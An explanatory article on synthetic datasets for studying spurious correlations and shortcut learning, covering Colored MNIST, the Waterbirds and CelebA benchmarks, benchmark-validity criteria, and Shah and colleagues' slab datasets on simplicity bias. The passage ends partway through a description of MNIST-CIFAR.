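# Synthetic datasets for studying spurious correlation and the development of learned features

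## What a spurious correlation is and how a dataset can be built to contain one

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of the inputs and the correct answer that holds in a model's training data but need not hold elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example, a hypothetical collection of photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels stand in desert. A network can classify these photographs almost perfectly by landscape, but it then fails on a cow photographed on a beach.

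This failure is hard to study carefully with real photographs, because nobody can list every property that is correlated with "cow" in a given collection or say how strong each correlation is. Researchers therefore also use synthetic datasets, in which a short program generates or alters every example. Whoever writes the program therefore knows which properties carry information about the answer and how often each one is misleading.

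### How a classifier ends up following the wrong property

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a few labels. To train one, engineers start with a neural network whose parameters are random, run labelled examples through it, and score each output with a loss function that grows as the output departs from the label. They then repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce the average loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard name for this procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is also called "standard training". ERM chooses the parameters θ that minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), the mean loss over the n training examples.

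That average does not depend on why an answer is right. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the procedure finds.

The usual test of a network is to hold back a random portion of the data and measure its accuracy on that. This reveals whether the network has merely memorised its examples, but not whether it relies on a spurious correlation, because the held-back data contains the same correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can tell them apart by at least three features: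 shape, location, or number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A three-layer fully connected network did well on new images of the same kind but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched category, because it had learned to use location. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image and could not have learned this rule, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

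### The vocabulary

A feature is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, whose value a researcher can state for each example. (Some authors also use the word for a unit inside the network.) The core feature is the one that defines the label, or that the designer wants the model to use. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data, but not necessarily elsewhere. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it.

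In statistics, "spurious" has a narrower meaning and describes a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase drives both, so neither causes the other, but the correlation is stable and either can be used to predict the other quite well. Machine learning researchers rarely apply this causal test. Very few of the 65 papers that Bell and Wang coded in a first round relied on it. The researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalise, whether a person would use it, or whether it did harm.

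Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task the designer intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious when it connects the label to a feature that is not relevant to the intended task. For example, the background of a bird photo is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird from its body, but relevant if the task is to classify birds by habitat. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) instead requires the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label and to occur with more than one class. The first survey objects that this definition excludes features that match the label in every available example. The objection seems right, and it matters for synthetic work because several designs deliberately make both the intended and the spurious feature perfectly predictive.

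A feature's predictivity is the probability that it gives the right label on its own. With two equally common labels, a predictivity of 50% means the feature carries no information about the label. A feature's availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input, regardless of its predictivity. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) introduced both terms in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* because networks sometimes prefer the less predictive of two features, which predictivity alone cannot explain.

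### Colored MNIST, worked through

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-label problem with a planted colour cue. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which serves for both training and scoring.
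3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training set, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test set.
4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Step 2 mislabels a quarter of the images so that the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy everywhere. The colour is based on the final label, including the errors, so it can predict that label more accurately than the digit does. A rule that uses only one of the two features then scores as follows:

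| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Both together | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The 85% assumes training sets of equal size, as in the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes, with 30,000 images in each.

On the pooled training data, a predictor that uses both colour and digit is no more accurate than one that uses colour alone. Given the label, colour and digit err independently, so when an image's colour points to label 1 and its digit points to label 0, label 1 has weight 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 and label 0 has weight 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Colour is right in about 65% of such conflicts, so always following it gives the highest accuracy. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach the same result by reducing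 the problem to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. With labels coded as −1 and +1, their standard-training predictor outputs 0.89 when both bits point to +1 and 0.31 when only the colour does. The digit changes the predictor's confidence but never its decision, and the predictor is wrong on 90% of the test set.

Even an ideal statistician with unlimited pooled data would fail the test on Colored MNIST, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. A network's failure is therefore not, by itself, evidence that networks tend to rely on easy features. The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90% between the two training sets, while the digit's agreement stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the two sets so that a training method could exploit this difference.

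Trained networks come close to these calculated accuracies but do not match them. Over ten runs, Arjovsky and colleagues' fully connected networks averaged 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data under standard training. The same kind of network, given grayscale images, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. No rule based on colour and digit class can exceed 85% on new data drawn from the training distribution, so the networks that scored 87.4% probably memorised some training examples. The 17.1% suggests that they did not always follow colour. If their predictions depended only on colour and digit class, they would have to follow the digit class in about 11% of the cases where the two conflict to reach that score.

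Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. Sagawa and colleagues divide a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Colored MNIST has four groups. In training, the colour-only rule is right on every image in the two groups where colour matches the label and wrong on every image in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% although its average is 85%. The digit-only rule scores 75% in all four groups. Similar gaps appear in ordinary data. On a collection of sentence pairs where words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, Sagawa and colleagues measured 82.5% average accuracy and 65.7% worst-group accuracy for a standard language model of the time.

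### What the designer controls

Predictivity is the easiest property to set because it takes one flip probability per feature, which is partly why the construction remains in use. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) trains on three strengths of colour association, then tests with the association kept, removed and reversed. Because the generating probabilities are known, it can report each method's distance from the best attainable accuracy, a figure that nobody can compute for photographs. Designers can also add features. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) rotates the digits by a set angle to add a second nuisance factor beside colour.

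Colored MNIST gives little control over the difficulty of its features. Every inked pixel shows the colour, whereas recognising a digit means comparing many pixels, and the dataset has no parameter for bringing the two closer in difficulty. Other constructions have such a parameter. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, define a feature's difficulty by the simplest network that can extract it. A single linear layer can extract their easy feature, but their hard one requires an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), which no linear layer can compute.

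A designer can also correlate the two features with each other beyond what the label accounts for. In Colored MNIST, this extra correlation is zero. Hermann and colleagues make it adjustable by drawing both features from a bell-shaped distribution with a chosen covariance. They note that some reliance on the shortcut is optimal when the features correlate, so they compare a trained model with the best possible classifier instead of treating all reliance as a fault.

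The designer also chooses the number of input dimensions and examples, which vary widely between studies. Hermann and Lampinen trained on 256 binary vectors of 32 elements, Hermann and colleagues on 3,200 vectors of 100 dimensions, and *GRIT* (2025) on a Colored MNIST variant with 25,000 digits per training set. These numbers can change the result. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a network with many parameters may memorise the few examples where the shortcut fails and never learn the core feature from them.

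### Using a feature, representing it, and learning it

Researchers use these datasets to study which features a model relies on, which it represents, and when it learns each one. The answers can differ for the same network, so each question needs its own measurement.

A model's reliance on a feature is how far its outputs change when someone alters that feature or makes it uninformative. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) randomise a feature by replacing its value in each test example with one drawn at random from the data. They leave everything else unchanged and measure accuracy again. If accuracy falls to 50% when they randomise one feature and does not change when they randomise all the others, the model depends on that feature alone. On Colored MNIST, randomising the colours would reduce the colour-only rule's accuracy to 50% and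 leave the digit-only rule's at 75%.

The alternative is a conflict test, a test set in which the core and spurious features point to different labels. The Colored MNIST test set is mostly of this kind, since colour and digit class disagree on 70% of its images. A conflict test shows which feature determines the prediction when the two disagree, but it can miss substantial reliance on the other feature. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets. The standard-training predictor follows the digit in every conflict, so its accuracy stays at 90% even when the correlation between colour and label reverses. But it still uses colour, and its output drops from 0.94 to 0.45 when colour contradicts the digit. Its squared-error loss rises from about 0.15 in training to 0.28 in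 the reversed test, whereas a predictor that ignores colour has a loss of 0.18 in both.

What a model represents depends on its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Hermann and Lampinen freeze a network, record one layer's activations for many images, and train a decoder, here a single linear layer, to read a chosen feature from them. The decoder's accuracy is the feature's decodability, which measures only whether the information is present in a form a simple classifier can read. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour, shape and texture well above chance from the upper layers of untrained networks, which were not using these features for any task.

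The opposite mistake is to assume that a feature is unimportant because it leaves only a faint trace in a network's activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report an easy feature and a hard one, both without error on held-out data. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one for around 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation would show clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation of a feature only if a decoder can read the feature from it and intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

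Part of that imbalance comes from the order of learning. Lampinen (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that features learned earlier tend to be represented more strongly, even when the network ends up computing all of them equally well. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The finished network is therefore a poor guide to when each feature was learned, so researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at successive points in training, and repeat a measurement on each. A reliance curve shows when a feature begins to affect the network's answers, while a decodability curve may start high, because untrained networks already contain information about the features, and then fall. Hermann and Lampinen found that features irrelevant to the task were harder to decode after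 training than before it, but they compared only those two points, so dating the decline would require checkpoints in between.

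## What benchmarks made from photographs leave uncontrolled

Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most popular image benchmarks for spurious correlation, use photographs instead of coloured digits. Waterbirds images are composites of birds and backgrounds taken from real photographs, while CelebA is a collection of unaltered celebrity portraits. In both, researchers know how often one chosen feature occurs with the label, but they know much less about everything else in the pictures.

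### How the two datasets work

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and a mask marking each bird's pixels. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird", then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the combinations that are rare in training have enough images for a usable score.

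CelebA contains 202,599 images with 40 yes-or-no attributes, according to *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026). Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. They could not set the strength of this correlation or produce more images of the rare group.

| Waterbirds training group | Images | CelebA training group | Images |
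|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,057 | Dark-haired man | about 67,000 |
| Landbird on water | about 184 | Blond woman | about 23,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond man | 1,387 |

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact counts. The approximate counts follow from the 95% rule and the paper's figures for how unevenly labels and attributes occur.

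Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on each dataset. With standard training, test accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA it was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, so the Waterbirds network had fitted the 56 training images of waterbirds on land but still misclassified 40% of the images in its worst test group.

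These worst-group figures depend on training settings. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data and 21.3% with a strong penalty on large parameters, while Yang and colleagues got 69.1% after searching for good settings. The CelebA figures are also imprecise because the test set contains only 180 blond men, as *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out. A score of 41.1% is 74 of those 180, with a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way.

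### What researchers do not know about the images

In the CelebA training set, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Slightly more than half of the non-blond people are women, although *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* describes most of them as male. The best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for both women and men, which is right 85% of the time, so knowing only a person's gender doesn't improve accuracy. In Colored MNIST, by comparison, colour raised accuracy from 50% to 85%.

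Blond men are thus rare partly because blond people are rare. Yang and colleagues call this class imbalance and treat it as a separate problem from spurious correlation. They find both problems in CelebA, and both plus an uneven mix of backgrounds in Waterbirds. The rarity of the blond label does not fully explain the failure on CelebA, though. In one of their results with standard training, accuracy averaged over the two labels was 93.4%, so the network must have recognised at least 86.8% of blond people, but its accuracy on the worst group, presumably blond men, was 62.6%.

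Other cues also correlate with the label. Sagawa and colleagues tested this indirectly with group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group and therefore requires group labels. They replaced the gender attribute with "wearing lipstick" and added four distractors such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, against 86.7% with the true attribute and 37.8% under standard training. Lipstick can stand in for gender because the two are correlated. For the same reason, a drop in accuracy on blond men does not show which visible cue the network used. The background in Waterbirds also combines several cues, since oceans differ from forests in colour, texture and brightness. The pasted bird keeps the lighting and pose of its original photograph, and these may differ between seabirds and forest birds.

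*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. The two are hard to tell apart in CelebA, where blond men could be rare because they are rare in the population or because of how the celebrities or photographs were chosen.

Some labels in Waterbirds are probably wrong. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) notes that the CUB images came from Flickr and that crowd workers, not biologists, filtered them. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used corrected species labels and dropped 119 images whose true species was not in CUB. A wrong species often leaves the land/water label unchanged, so it is unclear how many of the land/water labels are wrong. Even a low error rate could matter. If 1% of the 3,498 "landbirds on land" were really waterbirds,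 the training set would contain 35 waterbirds on land mislabeled as landbirds, compared with 56 labeled correctly.

Nor does either dataset come with a measure of how hard its features are to extract. The difficulty depends on the network's earlier training, since Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained weights, as most users of these benchmarks do. Yang and colleagues varied the pretraining and kept the same architecture, a vision transformer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under standard training was:

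- 51.2% after pretraining on ImageNet-1K (1.2 million labelled photographs)
- 69.9% after ImageNet-21K (14 million)
- 82.7% after SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags)
- 39.6% and 40.4% for two CLIP models, which had learned from 2.32 billion and 400 million image-text pairs

This 43-point range is about twice the gap between the best and worst methods in their main Waterbirds comparison. A Waterbirds score therefore depends on the pretraining at least as much as on the method.

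A benchmark's name does not reliably identify its training data. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) uses a "Waterbirds" training set with no birds on mismatched backgrounds and a "CelebA" training set with only blond women and non-blond men. In both, the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly, so nothing in the training images shows which feature the designer intended.

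### Why the choice of benchmark changes the winner

These unknowns matter more because different benchmarks often favour different methods, as Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They first reanalysed the published results of Yang and colleagues. DFR, which refits only the last layer of a trained network, was the best method on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 91.0%. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass or water, it was second worst, with 23.7%. Across methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

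The reversal appears when every method knows the group labels and Yang and colleagues choose the models by their test scores. When the group labels were unknown, DFR was best on both benchmarks, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. A likely reason for the reversal is that NICO++ has 360 combinations of object and context, at least one of them with no training images, so a method that balances groups has very little data to balance. Without group labels, it balances the 60 objects instead. Some of the NICO++ ranking may also be noise. Several methods scored exactly 40.0% or 33.3% with no variation over three runs, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images. But DFR's average accuracy on NICO++ was also lower, at 75.6% against 84.5% for standard training, so small test groups don't fully explain its poor result.

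In Bell and colleagues' own experiments, which selected models on validation data, a different method led on each of three benchmarks. LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, led on Waterbirds with 86.98%. DFR led on CelebA with 87.78%. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly, led on NICO++ with 37.78%.

### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues then asked which benchmarks deserve trust. They evaluated eight from Yang and colleagues' collection with 22 methods (Yang and colleagues counted 20) and proposed three requirements:

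1. Standard training must fail. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. The benchmark must tell methods apart. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. Similar benchmarks must agree, which they call convergent validity.

The third requirement needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues argue that three things determine how a benchmark behaves: how strongly the spurious feature goes with the label, how hard that feature is to learn, and how hard the intended label is to learn. They combine all three in one statistic:

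K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X and Y are the images (or texts) and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a model from standard training. M_RW is the same kind of model trained with each example's loss multiplied by N/N_g, where N is the size of the training set and N_g is the size of the example's group. On Waterbirds, the weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land and about 1.4 for a landbird on land. K is therefore high when discouraging the shortcut makes the correct answers in the worst group much more probable. For a single image, if the standard model gave the correct label a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted model gave it 0.8, K would be log 4, or about 1.39.

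For each pair of benchmarks, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' scores and checked whether the correlation declined as the difference in K grew. The last column below gives the rate of decline, so higher is better. They added Colored MNIST and two datasets of their own. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, but the region is so hard to see in them that no practical spurious correlation exists.

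| Benchmark (label; suspected spurious feature) | K | Spread over groups | Spread over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (blond hair; gender) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (finding in chest X-ray; race and gender) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds (bird type; background) | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds (bird type; background) | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
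| CivilComments (toxic comment; group mentioned) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST (digit class; colour) | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants (kind; region) | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cat or dog; indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (object; background) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (sentence relation; negation) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

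Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, meaning reweighting made the worst group's correct labels less probable. This fits the explanation that NICO++ is hard more because some groups have few examples than because of a shortcut.

The table also shows that the strength of a correlation does not reliably predict its effect. Yang and colleagues measured the association between label and spurious feature at 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA, where 1 is a perfect association, yet CelebA has the higher K.

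The argument for checking benchmarks this way seems sound, but some of the individual verdicts are weak. Animals vs. Plants has a spread of 6.47 over groups although its designers made sure it had no usable shortcut, so unequal group accuracy is not enough to show that a model relies on one. The cut-off for telling methods apart also separates close scores, since Animals vs. Plants passes with 2.96 and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. Waterbirds probably gets the top score for convergent validity partly because Citybirds is a near-copy with the same K. The MultiNLI verdict seems to depend on comparing K between a language model and image networks, which Bell and colleagues say one cannot do.

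They also tested whether K helps in choosing a method for a new dataset. For each of eight datasets, they used the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight. But on average over all eight, it was about 0.5 points worse than using the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks, mainly because it lost 7.7 points on MetaShift.

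### What changing Waterbirds showed

Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds one property at a time to check that K measured what they intended. They reran Sagawa and colleagues' generating program with different proportions of matched backgrounds, and K rose with the strength of the correlation. Adding random noise to the backgrounds lowered K because the background became less useful as a cue. A plain grey background had the same effect as pure noise. Background noise did not lower K in a version with no correlation between bird and background. Noise on the birds raised K because it made the intended feature harder to use.

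Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, responded only to the first of these changes because it is calculated from the labels and attributes, not the pixels. But K became worse at detecting the correlation when Bell and colleagues flipped some of the background annotations at random.

These experiments are the closest that Waterbirds comes to a controlled dataset, and they support the claim that a feature's difficulty matters separately from its predictivity. But noise controls difficulty only crudely, because the outline of a bird stays visible under heavy noise and a network can memorise noise. The procedure also doesn't put the difficulty of the bird and the background on a common scale. CelebA allows even less control, because Bell and colleagues could change its correlation only by leaving images out.

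### Use of these benchmarks since 2024

Bell and colleagues argued that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels record annotators' perceptions and could harm people who do not fit them. Researchers have largely kept using it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), for example, uses CelebA along with Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This shows how established these datasets are, but it is little evidence of whether the criticism is right.

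*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises such benchmarks for covering a narrow task with groups known in advance. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which take both images and text, on Waterbirds without training them on it. It warns that the models' mistakes may come from the unnatural look of the pasted images rather than from the background. All the models still showed a gap linked to the background, which the paper interprets as reliance on a spurious correlation. Pasting alone would not explain that gap, since every image is a composite. But a gull in a bamboo forest may be less familiar to a model than a gull on a lake, which could contribute to the gap.

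### Which confounds a constructed dataset removes

When a program generates every example, as with the drawn shapes and binary vectors of other studies, a researcher can remove the following problems:

- Unlisted cues. A designer can still overlook one, such as the smaller size of the moons in the stars and moons dataset, but anyone can find it by examining the program.
- Unknown label errors. The error rate is zero or a number the designer chose, such as the 25% in Colored MNIST.
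- Entangled imbalances. The designer can make one combination rare while keeping the labels and the spurious feature evenly balanced overall, which neither Waterbirds nor CelebA does.
- Small test groups. The program can produce thousands of examples of the rarest combination, where CelebA has 180.
- Unmeasured difficulty, provided that the construction includes a setting for it.
- The influence of pretraining, provided that the researcher starts from random parameters. This is much easier with simple generated inputs than with the 4,795 training photographs in Waterbirds.

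## Datasets that set how complex each decision boundary is

Shah and colleagues designed a family of datasets in which they control difficulty by choosing how many straight pieces a classifier's decision boundary needs. This boundary is the border between the inputs the classifier gives one label and those it gives the other. A simple feature needs only one threshold, while a more complex one needs four or six. The researchers used these datasets to measure simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to fit simpler functions first or exclusively.

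### The building blocks

Each example is a list of numbers, called features, with a label of −1 or +1. A program draws each feature from one of three kinds of block. In a linear block, the values for the two labels lie on opposite sides of zero. In a k-slab block, the values fall into k separate intervals, or slabs, whose labels alternate. By default, all values lie between −1 and 1, with a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring regions.

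| Block | Distance from zero, one label | Distance from zero, other label | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 to 1, negative side | 0.1 to 1, positive side | 1 |
| 3-slab | 0 to 0.27 | 0.47 to 1 | 2 |
| 5-slab | 0 to 0.12 and 0.76 to 1 | 0.32 to 0.56 | 4 |
| 7-slab | 0 to 0.06 and 0.57 to 0.69 | 0.26 to 0.37 and 0.89 to 1 | 6 |

The third kind, the noisy linear block, is a linear block in which a fraction p of the examples carries no information. Their values fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A threshold at zero gets half of them right by luck, so its accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% at the default p of 0.1. (The formula in the paper's appendix has p and 1 − p the wrong way round.)

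The complexity of a block is the smallest number of pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy on that block alone. This is 1 for a linear block and k − 1 for a k-slab block. Other constructions define complexity in other ways, such as the degree of a Boolean function.

Slab values are symmetric around zero for both labels, so a slab feature has no linear correlation with the label. The program puts fewer points in the outer slabs to give both labels the same variance. In a 5-slab block, the two outermost slabs together hold a quarter of their class, so the best single threshold classifies about 69% of points correctly.

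One flaw is that comparing a 5-slab block with a 7-slab block varies the width of the slabs as well as their number. The overall range and the gaps stay fixed, so each slab is 0.24 wide in the 5-slab block and 0.11 wide in the 7-slab block.

The main datasets combine these blocks:

- LMS-k has one linear feature, and all its other features are k-slabs.
- Noisy LMS-k is the same with a noisy linear feature.
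- MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab feature, and all its other features are 7-slabs.
- MS-5 has only 5-slab features.

By default, the data has 50 features and 40,000 or 50,000 training examples. Finally, the program applies a random rotation, so each of the 50 numbers a network receives is a mixture of all the features. Rotation preserves distances and straight lines, so the complexity of each feature stays the same, but a network can no longer get the simple feature from a single input.

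### A case with two features

In a plot of one linear feature x₁ (horizontal axis) and one 5-slab feature x₂ (vertical axis), without the rotation, the examples labelled +1 are on the right, in two horizontal bands where |x₂| is between 0.32 and 0.56. The examples labelled −1 are on the left, in three horizontal bands around x₂ = 0, near the top and near the bottom.

The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates the labels perfectly, and so do four horizontal lines at x₂ = ±0.22 and ±0.66. Both solutions pass within 0.1 of some examples, but a zigzag boundary that uses both features can stay farther away. Examples with opposite labels differ by at least 0.2 in each coordinate, so they are at least 0.28 apart in the plane, and a boundary halfway between them stays at least 0.14 from every example. This distance, called the margin, is how far an example must move before the classifier's answer can change.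 With 50 such features, the same calculation gives a possible margin of about 0.71.

A network's prediction at the point (0.5, 0) shows which boundary it has learned, because x₁ indicates +1 there and x₂ indicates −1. Shah and colleagues found that their networks learned the vertical line, although one might expect a large network to find the zigzag boundary, which is the most robust of the three.

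### How to read the randomisation test

Nobody can inspect a decision boundary over 50 mixed features by eye, so the randomisation test checks whether a network depends on a feature by replacing that feature's values with random ones from the data. Half of the new values come from examples with the same label, so a network that depends on this feature alone falls to 50% accuracy rather than zero.

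A network may still use a feature even if randomising it leaves accuracy unchanged. For example, if a network takes a majority vote of three perfectly predictive features, randomising any one of them leaves accuracy at 100% because the other two outvote it. Shah and colleagues therefore randomise all the complex features together. They also compare the network's raw output scores before and after, because if the complex features had contributed to those scores, randomising them would change the scores even where predictions stayed the same.

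The main summary metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores rank one label above the other. With balanced labels, random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### What the networks relied on

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest randomised | AUC, all others randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | linear | 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
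| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab | 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These figures cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks with one or two layers. The output scores also stayed essentially the same after Shah and colleagues randomised every complex feature, so the networks were not using those features even as weak evidence. When the researchers removed the simplest feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy from the slabs. This shows that neither the amount of data nor the size of the networks had prevented them from learning the complex features.

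On MS-(5,7), where neither kind of feature is linear, the networks used a feature that needs four pieces and ignored the features that need six. The bias is therefore not limited to a preference for linear features.

Even with one linear feature and 249 complex ones, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on the linear feature. The result was the same with four activation functions, three optimisers, dropout (which switches off random units during training), penalties on large parameters, and starting weights scaled by factors from 0.1 to 10.

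The networks' reliance on the simplest feature made them fragile. Shah and colleagues looked for small perturbations that would each ruin a network's predictions when added to every input. In the perturbations they found, more than 99% of the change was in the simplest feature.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

Even an ideal statistician would use colour to classify Colored MNIST, but would have no reason to prefer the linear feature in noisy LMS-7. That feature has a predictivity of 95%, while each 7-slab feature has a predictivity of 100%, and the test data comes from the same distribution as the training data.

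Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units. They tried 180 combinations of training settings and allowed up to 10 million parameter updates, but the networks still scored only 94.0% to 94.9% on the test data. Randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Without the linear feature, networks of the same sizes reached about 100%.

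Accuracy on the training data was 98.4% to 99.9%, although a threshold at zero on the linear feature misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples. The networks evidently memorised most of these instead of learning a slab feature that would classify them all correctly. A stronger penalty on large parameters stopped the memorising but left both training and test accuracy at 95%. This is the most striking of the slab results because here the bias lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. However, Shah and colleagues caution that a failed search over settings does not rule out that some variant of the training procedure would succeed.

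They also tried two standard ways of making predictions more reliable. One is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts. On MS-5, where all features are equally simple, different networks relied on different features, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20% over single networks that scored about 75%. On a version of noisy LMS-7 whose linear feature is right only 75% of the time, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes. Both comparisons used training sets deliberately small enough for single networks to overfit, so the 75% figure is weaker evidence of a bias toward the simple feature than the 95% result on the full dataset.

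Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered, within a set distance, to cause errors. Shah and colleagues tested it on data with ten 5-slab features with narrow gaps and ten 7-slab features with gaps three times as wide. A network that used all twenty could withstand alterations of up to about 0.62, and one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand up to 0.30. Networks trained against alterations of up to 0.25 became robust to them by combining several 5-slab features, and still did not use the 7-slabs. At 0.30 and above, where the 7-slabs become necessary, training failed and accuracy was 50%. This part of the experiment is hard to interpret, because results from a network that learned nothing don't reveal which features training favors.

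### MNIST-CIFAR, a version made from images

Shah and colleagues repeated the test on images that place an MNIST digit above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class combines the digit 0 with a car, and the other combines the digit 1 with a truck. The training set has 50,000 of these images. By construction, either half alone identifies the class perfectly, and the digit half serves as the linear feature.

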